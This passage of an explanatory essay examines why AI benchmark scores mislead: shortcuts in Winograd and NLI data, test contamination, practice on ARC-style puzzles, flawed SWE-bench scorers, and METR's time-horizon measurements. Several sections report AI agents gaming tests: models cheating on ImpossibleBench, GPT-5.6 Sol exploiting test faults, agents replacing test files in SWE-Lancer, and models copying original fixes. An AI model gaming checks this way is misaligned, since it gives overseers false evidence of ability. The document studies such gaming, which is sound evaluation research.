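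Their 2022 view of machine common sense rests on the errors of models from that time, so it isn't evidence about current systems. But their point about the test doesn't depend on current systems. If they are right about the models of 2019, a model could score 90% and still seriously lack common sense.

### Swapped names and paired sentences

Changing questions slightly can help show how a system reaches its answers. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) did this by swapping names. In one schema, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open. If the two names trade places, the right answer changes from Emma to Janie, but the reasoning needed stays the same. They could swap names this way in 131 of the sentences.

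The combination of 14 models scored 63.4% on these sentences before the names were swapped and 53.4% after. All of its answers should have changed, but only 44% did. The largest model tested, GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. With 131 sentences, 53.4% is not distinguishable from guessing, but 61.8% is better than guessing. The older combination's success therefore seems to have depended largely on the position of the names, and GPT-2's only partly. GPT-2 also correctly answered 92% of the sentences that word association could solve and 66% of the rest.

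Another approach gives credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored RoBERTa, the model behind the 90% result, this way after retraining it on WinoGrande. They also gave it damaged sentences that no person could answer. In one version they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had the two nouns as answer options.

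| What the model read | Winograd schemas, each sentence | Winograd schemas, both of a pair | WinoGrande, each sentence | WinoGrande, both of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Both nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Any system that makes mistakes will lose points under the stricter rule, so a fall from 89.7% to 79.4% isn't alarming on its own. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. The percentages imply that the model made 28 errors on 272 sentences, each in a different pair. In each of those pairs it must have chosen the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference. In the other 108 pairs it switched correctly, which it could not have done by simply preferring one noun.

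The damaged sentences lack the nouns, so nobody can tell what failed to fit into what, yet the model got both halves of a pair right 40% of the time. It presumably did this by checking which noun goes better with "too large" or "too small", which would also explain some of its success on the intact sentences. On WinoGrande, the score on the same test was only about six points above guessing, so the filter seems to have removed most such giveaways. The model solved even the damaged versions of the trophy pair, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised this famous example.

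### When half the question is enough

Other researchers had already found a larger problem by deleting part of the question. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The task is supposed to test whether the system understands how the sentences relate, so a system that sees only the second sentence should have to guess.

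In the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote one sentence that follows from it, one that might or might not be true, and one that contradicts it. One of the sentences they were given describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the sentence that follows, a worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock. For the one that might or might not be true, the worker added a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

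To work quickly, many of the workers who wrote the second sentences took the same shortcuts, such as adding "not" to contradict the first sentence, or adding a purpose to write something it neither implied nor contradicted. The wording of the second sentence therefore hinted at the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) tested how well a program could do with such hints alone. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentences, and used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in them, chose the right label about 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on a more varied dataset. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

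*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the second sentence. Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could label machine-written second sentences with high accuracy without seeing the first. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on those written by people, which suggests that sentences from different models share some patterns.

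Shortcuts can also arise when the right and wrong answers come from different sources. In SWAG, a test of common sense, a system reads the start of a scene, such as someone lifting a piñata, and picks the most plausible of four continuations. People wrote the right continuations, and a language model generated the wrong ones. Trichelair and colleagues removed the start of the scene and trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the continuations alone. It scored 70.0%, compared with 80.9% with the whole question and 25% for guessing. Most of its success could therefore have come from recognising which sentence a person had written.

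A system that sees the whole question might still answer by understanding it, without using the shortcut. To find out whether it does, a tester has to change the items so that the shortcut stops working, as Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao did in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019).

In one reasoning test, each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the system must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. For example, one item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. But it reached 71% when it was given only the two assumptions. The most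 useful clue was the word "not", which appeared more often in the right assumption.

Niven and Kao then made a second copy of each item with the claim reversed. When the claim is changed to "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the assumption about redirecting becomes the right answer. Every word in the assumptions now occurs equally often in right and wrong answers, so no single word can be used to predict the answer. Someone who follows the argument should find the copies about as easy as the originals. BERT averaged 50% after it was retrained on the balanced items, and its best run reached 53%.

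BERT is much smaller than current models, and its collapse doesn't show that later models rely on the word "not". But researchers still find similar shortcuts in newer benchmarks, including visual ones. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025), Ellis Brown and colleagues trained a language model on the text of part of a visual test, without the pictures or videos, and tested it on the rest. All four benchmarks they examined had shortcuts that a model could exploit without seeing the images or videos. For example, if most rooms in a set of videos are about the same size, a model can estimate the size of the next room without watching the video.

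Brown and colleagues recommend that designers run a blind model on their own tests before anyone else does, and remove the items it can answer. This also gives a rough estimate of how well a system can do without the target capability, which published scores leave out. The estimate is a minimum, because a better classifier might score higher. But the designer has to know what to hide from the model, which is obvious for a question about a picture and much less obvious for one that is supposed to need common sense.

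### Test questions in the training data

A system that has already seen the test items can answer them without relying on a regularity in them. Language models train on text from the web, where people post test questions. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts in which 58.2% of the original Winograd sentences appeared in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, and around 30% in the Pile, another such collection. Calling the items "Google-proof" had always depended on the answers not being online. WinoGrande is better protected because its makers never published the answers to its test set, although they did publish the answers to a smaller validation set, which many researchers use instead.

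The usual check for contamination is to search the training text for long runs of words from the test. The developers of GPT-3, for example, looked for runs of 13 words. The check requires the training text, which most companies don't release, and it misses reworded questions.

Test items found in training data may not have affected the score. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items in RedPajama. Each appeared once, in an academic paper. Four LLaMA models trained on this text did not do significantly better on those items than on the rest, but with only 22 items, the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of ten percentage points. The more persuasive evidence is that 22 items out of 1,267 can't change the overall score by more than about 1.7 points.

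They also reworded the questions, moving the blank to the end of the sentence and keeping the meaning. All the models did worse. The best, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70% on the validation set. To see whether memory was the reason, they compared 100 of the original Winograd sentences, which the models had probably seen, with 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, which they probably had not. The ten models in this comparison averaged 82% on the Winograd sentences and 68% on the WinoGrande items. After rewording, both averages were about 58%.

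The advantage of the famous sentences disappeared when their wording changed, which is hard to explain unless the models had learned that wording. But the unseen items also lost about nine points, which memory can't explain. A change in scoring that the rewording required may be one reason. The score on the original items depended on the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank, while the score on the reworded items depended on the probability it assigned to the answer itself. Some of the new sentences may also have been awkward, since three annotators agreed on the acceptability of only 85% of a sample. Shortcuts therefore contributed at most about nine points, and possibly much less.

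### A fresh copy of GSM8K

A cleaner test for memorised items is to write new ones that match the old as closely as possible and keep them secret. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and called the set GSM1k. They checked that it resembled GSM8K in the number of steps per problem, the size of the answers and the proportion that people could solve. Without that check, a lower score on the new problems could mean only that they were harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

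Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to about eight percentage points. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A gap of two or three points in either direction could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's problems, which is very high if the model has memorised them. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This supports memorisation as only part of the explanation, since some models had a large gap without assigning the text an unusually high probability. Their developers might have trained them on very similar problems, or picked the version of the model that scored best on GSM8K.

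Even the models whose scores dropped most from GSM8K to GSM1k solved most of the new problems expected from their GSM8K scores. A model that drops from 80% to 72%, for example, keeps nine-tenths of its score on problems it can't have seen. Contamination had therefore inflated some published scores, but it wasn't the main source of any of them. Because GSM1k's problems are deliberately of the same kind as GSM8K's, its scores can't be used to distinguish general skill at mathematical reasoning from extensive practice at short word problems.

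### Practice on puzzles of the same kind

ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, was supposed to make practising for the test useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but requires longer reasoning. Both are meant to measure the ability to work out something new from very few examples.

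Keeping the puzzles private prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still practise on similar ones. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could arrange this. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because each puzzle has an exact answer. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process, if necessary for millions of puzzles. Any private puzzle is then likely to resemble one the model has already practised, so it has much less to work out for itself.

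The Foundation, which runs the benchmark, believes that something like this happened with leading models on both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as arrays of whole numbers, each standing for a colour. The Foundation's instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

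The model is unlikely to have guessed correctly by luck. There are ten colours, so someone who knew the list but not the code would match both numbers correctly about once in 90 tries. The model had evidently learned the format well enough to recognise it from bare numbers. This is good evidence that ARC-AGI material was in its training data, but weaker evidence of practice on millions of puzzles, because the public puzzles and their colours had been online for years and a model could have learned the code from those alone. The Foundation presents the episode as only one piece of evidence.

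More direct evidence that practice raises scores comes from the Foundation's 2025 competition. A team from Nvidia won with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which the team had trained on artificially generated puzzles and trained further during the test. It solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The rules allowed this training, and the result shows that practice on generated puzzles can help a model solve puzzles its developers have never seen.

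### When practice produces the ability

People learn by practising, and nobody calls a child's exam result invalid because the child practised. Similarly, if a model has practised until it can do any item of a certain kind, it may be wrong to say that it lacks the ability.

The strength of this reply depends on the target capability. If people want to know whether a model can do school arithmetic, it doesn't matter much how the model learned, provided that it can solve new problems. The reply is much weaker for ARC-AGI, which is meant to test how a model deals with something unfamiliar. Practice may give a model a real skill at grid puzzles, but it also makes the puzzles familiar, so success on them is no longer evidence about how the model handles novelty. The Foundation accepts that the models can now adapt to some tasks well beyond their training, and aren't only remembering, but it doubts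 that their ARC-AGI scores still measure how far this ability goes.

Common sense is a harder case because it includes both knowledge and the ability to use it. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a Winograd sentence in which a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel, and a WinoGrande training item that mentions that steel is harder than wood. A model could learn this fact from the training item and use it to solve the sentence. But it would not learn anything about other materials, such as styrofoam, and there are far too many such facts to learn one at a time from practice questions.

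The way a model's score rises with training can indicate whether it already had the knowledge being tested. If it did, and only needs to learn what the question is asking, a few hundred examples should improve its score a lot, and more should add little. If it is learning facts from the items, its score should keep rising slowly as it sees new ones. BERT and RoBERTa improved slowly. ALBERT improved sharply after about 500 examples and then slowly, so it may have had some of the knowledge beforehand. Before training, none of the three models did better than guessing when they had to get both halves of a WinoGrande pair right.

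Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models had learned most of what they knew about the task from the practice items. That was reasonable for models from 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't fit later ones. Gevers and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with only a few examples to show it the format, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4's developers found about 0.9% of a sample of WinoGrande's items in its training data, far too few to explain the score. GPT-4 must have learned most of what it needed from ordinary text. The score covers only single sentences in their original wording, though, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

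Testing a model on new items of the same kind, such as those in GSM1k, can show that it isn't relying on memorised answers. Swapping names, reversing claims and rewording questions can show that it isn't relying on surface features, as long as people still find the altered items easy. Neither check can show that the ability extends beyond the kind of question the model has practised.

To test whether a model understands how things fit, a tester needs a different task that depends on the same knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues note that the facts behind the trophy sentence also apply to loading a container or fitting a picture on a page. A model that has learned only to resolve pronouns may fail at these tasks, while one that understands how things fit should do fairly well without further practice. If a model fails, the amount of practice it needs to catch up is also informative, because someone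 who understands the principle usually needs little.

If a benchmark is meant to measure the ability to handle novelty, the test itself has to consist of unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation now recommends that designers make their private items different in kind from anything they publish, and it changed the format entirely for ARC-AGI-3, which uses small interactive games. However, designers can't fully guarantee that such items are new to a model without knowing what its developers trained it on.

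## Automatic scorers that accept bad work and reject good work

A school mathematics problem has one right answer, so a program can mark it by comparing two numbers. Programming is harder to mark because two people who fix the same bug will write different code, and both may be right. Programming benchmarks therefore usually score code with tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are fast and cheap to run, but they check only what their writers thought of, and some require details that were not in the task instructions.

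### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its items from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. It tests agents, which are language models that work in steps and can use tools such as a command line. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the agent receives a project's code and a real bug report, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code) that fixes the bug.

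A developer on the project has already fixed the same bug and written tests for the fix. The benchmark runs these tests, which the agent never sees, on the agent's patch. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. These 500, called SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version.

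Suppose a library function splits a bill by dividing the total by the number of people and rounding down to the cent. A user reports that splitting $10 three ways gives shares of $3.33, which leaves a cent unpaid. The hidden test splits $10 three ways and checks that the shares add up to $10. An older test checks that $10 split two ways gives $5 each.

One agent writes a patch that passes both tests by adding a cent to the last share whenever the shares fall short of the total. But $20 split three ways gives shares of $6.66, which fall two cents short, so the function still loses a cent. Another agent's patch handles every amount correctly, but its 200 uncommented lines duplicate a rounding function the library already has. This patch passes too, though the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would probably send it back.

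The same test could also reject a correct patch. If it required the shares to be $3.33, $3.33 and $3.34, in that order, it would fail a patch that gave the extra cent to the first person, even though the bug report didn't specify an order.

### What maintainers would accept

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. One possible explanation, which METR went on to investigate, was that much of the code that passes tests still needs a lot of work.

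In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed all the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept as it stood.

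Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

In one of the four, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Its function did the same thing as the developer's and passed a thorough set of tests. But it was longer, it ignored an existing function for counting characters, and it checked its inputs in ways the project didn't need. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes. A user who only wanted the function to work might not have fixed them. METR also notes that both projects have much stricter standards than most.

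Four patches are too few to support a percentage, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both problems. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it. METR paid four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them which patches came from an AI. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

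METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. Because their verdicts are noisy, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they would accept for 34% of the problems scores 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass automatic scoring.

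The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the reported problem, broke other code, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. If a patch leaves the bug in place, the scorer was wrong to pass it. If the patch works but is badly written, the scorer is right that the bug is gone, and the mistake is treating a pass as a sign of usable work. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which tests can't detect.

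METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. It's unclear whether the gap is growing, because it seemed to widen across all five models but not clearly among those that were the best available when released.

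### An agent that does nothing

Benchmarks now also test agents on web browsing, customer service and computer security, where the scorer has to judge the state in which the agent leaves a website or a database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, for two faults. A benchmark lacks outcome validity if its scorer can be wrong about whether the agent completed the task. It lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task without the target capability, or can't complete it despite having the capability. Seven of the ten benchmarks lacked outcome validity, and seven lacked task validity.

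In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The scorer marks these tasks correct if the booking records are unchanged at the end, so an agent that sends an empty reply also passes. Since 38% of the airline tasks are impossible requests, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In the shop, only 6% of the tasks are impossible, so doing nothing scores much lower.

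Passing one of the impossible airline tasks is no evidence of ability, because an agent that does nothing passes all of them. The GPT-4o agent may still be more useful than one that does nothing. It probably completed many of the tasks that require a change to the records, which an inactive agent always fails. The average score hides this difference by combining the two kinds of task. Reporting a separate score for each kind would help, as would checking whether the agent told the customer why the change was impossible.

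Zhu and colleagues found larger errors in other benchmarks. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, the agent could replace the test files and score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout, and overstated how often the code was correct by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, gave scores that were too low because real websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

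Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems with incorrect patches. This is far below METR's figure of roughly half, mainly because the earlier researchers checked only whether the code behaved correctly, while METR's maintainers also judged whether they would want it in their project. Even the smaller error affects rankings because leading systems have such similar scores. By Zhu and colleagues' account, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

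### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

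In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the code. In one case, a user asked for a diagram-drawing tool to read the type labels in Python programs. The developer who fixed this created a function called "get_annotation", and the tests load it by name. The bug report never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a different function name fails before the tests check anything.

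In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, a developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the benchmark's description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure is a share of 138 problems, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without knowing the hidden requirements, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Differences between leading models would then depend largely on which ones guessed or remembered the developers' choices. OpenAI found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly, and all the models OpenAI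 examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

METR's maintainers, by contrast, found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a correct patch. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, while METR looked at a small and unsystematic set of failures. A patch can also fail an unfair test and be bad for other reasons, in which case a maintainer would reject it anyway.

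Because of how OpenAI chose problems, its audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Models consistently pass problems whose tests accept almost anything, so those problems would never have entered the audit. The 59.4% is evidence about false fails, and it doesn't show that the scores were too low overall.

OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random problems from the benchmark. The audit, which used Claude for at least part of the analysis, found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one problem, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another, the original developers had mistakenly made the rule "is not one of" do the same thing as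 "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake, so an agent that wrote the rule correctly would fail.

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems, and OpenAI had them checked in two ways. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five reviewing each problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken.

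This time the auditors found tests that were too lenient, tests that were too strict, and prompts that left out requirements or misled the model. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The real share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures.

Models also passed some of the broken problems. The model with the best score, 80.3%, failed only 19.7% of the benchmark. Since at least 27.4% of the problems are broken on the lower count, it must have passed broken problems amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement or found the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already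 dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI attributes many of the flaws to how the tests were originally written. Developers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make them fair to someone who has read only the bug report. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models. This should make the descriptions and tests match better, but it costs more than collecting existing problems.

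### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A program can apply a puzzle's rules exactly, so marking errors should be rarer for puzzles than for software. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a program checked that each was legal and that the last one completed the puzzle.

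The models did well on small puzzles and then failed almost completely beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at around eight (255 moves). The Apple researchers took this as a sign of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the scoring had confused limits on reasoning with limits on output. Models write text in short pieces called tokens, and each move takes about ten. With 15 disks, the full list of 32,767 moves needs about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen puts the models' output limits at 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, so no model could have given a complete answer, however well it understood the puzzle.

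The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. With eight disks the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. The lower limit starts to matter at 13 disks and the higher one at 14. In an earlier version of the paper, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, because he assumed that they repeated the whole list after every step. He corrected this after commenters pointed out that they didn't. In the revised paper, he argues that models often stop early by choice, and cites one that described the pattern and then stopped to avoid a long answer.

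That may account for some of the failures, but Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255. A model that understood the method but stopped to save space would instead give an incomplete list of correct moves.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and the rules restrict who may be left with whom. The Apple researchers used a boat for three people, and some of their puzzles had six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the known result that with a boat for k people, where k is three or less, the puzzle can be solved for at most 2k − 1 pairs, so a boat for three allows at most five. A model that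 correctly replied that the larger puzzles had no solution would have scored zero on them.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because the models were already failing at river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. The unsolvable puzzles had produced false fails, but they didn't cause the collapse.

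Strict marking can also make a gradual weakness look like a sudden one. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one error spoils the whole answer, its chance of solving a puzzle with m steps is

P(solved) = pᵐ

Lawsen applies this formula to tokens, but it also works for moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten. Its score would fall sharply even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. This can't be the full explanation either. In one comparison, Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with 12, so its accuracy per move seems to have varied with the size of the puzzle. And at 99% per move, it would have solved an 11-move river crossing nine times out of ten.

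Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and nearly all the programs worked. Lawsen acknowledges running few trials. The models may also have memorized the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues object that writing a known program doesn't test whether a model can carry out many steps itself.

Much of this disagreement is about which capability the puzzle is meant to test. A working program is good evidence that a model knows how to solve the puzzle, and a mistake in the middle of a long list of moves is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The list is the better test of whether a model can follow a procedure reliably. In one experiment, the Apple researchers gave the models the method and asked them only to follow it, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This suggests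 that their main difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was carrying out the steps, which is a real weakness but narrower than the paper's title implies.

### Three time horizons for one model

An agent can also look for ways to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the task or each other. For instance, the tests may require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. An agent can pass only by cheating, so every pass is false. GPT-5 cheated most often, in 76% of cases.

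On an ordinary benchmark nobody knows in advance which passes are false, and someone has to decide how to count a run in which the model cheated. In June 2026 METR found that this decision could change its result more than twentyfold. It was measuring the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR finds it by giving a model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the results:

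P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes people, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and T is the time horizon. When t equals T, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon depends heavily on the scorer. When METR applied the method to the patches in its 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, but about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the patch. Both figures are rough, because SWE-bench problems don't vary enough in length to fit the curve well.

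GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test software, or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
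| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. The 71-hour figure leaves out the runs with cheating, which removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so its interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure follows from METR's normal rule, but it depends on how well METR detected the cheating and on the decision to treat every instance as a failure.

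Each treatment also depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed all of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have completed them all. Leaving them out works only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when a task is too hard for it. But a model may also cheat on a task it can solve honestly because cheating is quicker, so a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task.

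The 11.3-hour figure isn't quite a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success and raises it. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks.

METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

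## Test conditions and comparisons with people

Even if a scorer marks every answer correctly, the result can depend on the conditions of the test. These include the time allowed, the tools a system may use, the form in which it receives a question and how much it can remember from one step to the next. If people take the same test for comparison, a machine may beat them or lose to them because of a difference in conditions that has little to do with the target capability.

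### Watson's buzzer

In February 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering system, played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

On Jeopardy!, the host reads a clue and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. The buzzers work only once the host has finished and a light has come on, and pressing too early locks a player out for a quarter of a second. Good players therefore try to predict the end of the clue from the host's rhythm. IBM's Watson received each clue as text and an electronic signal when the buzzers went live, and it could then press a physical buzzer within about a hundredth of a second. Ken Jennings, one of its human opponents, wrote in Slate afterwards that even in games between people, the player fastest on the buzzer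 wins more often than the fastest thinker.

Buzzer speed can greatly change how many clues a player answers, even when all the players know equally much. Suppose three players each know the answer to 70% of the clues, independently of one another. If they are equally fast, each gets to answer about 32% of the clues. If one of them always wins the buzzer when it knows the answer, that player answers 70% and the other two answer about 14% each.

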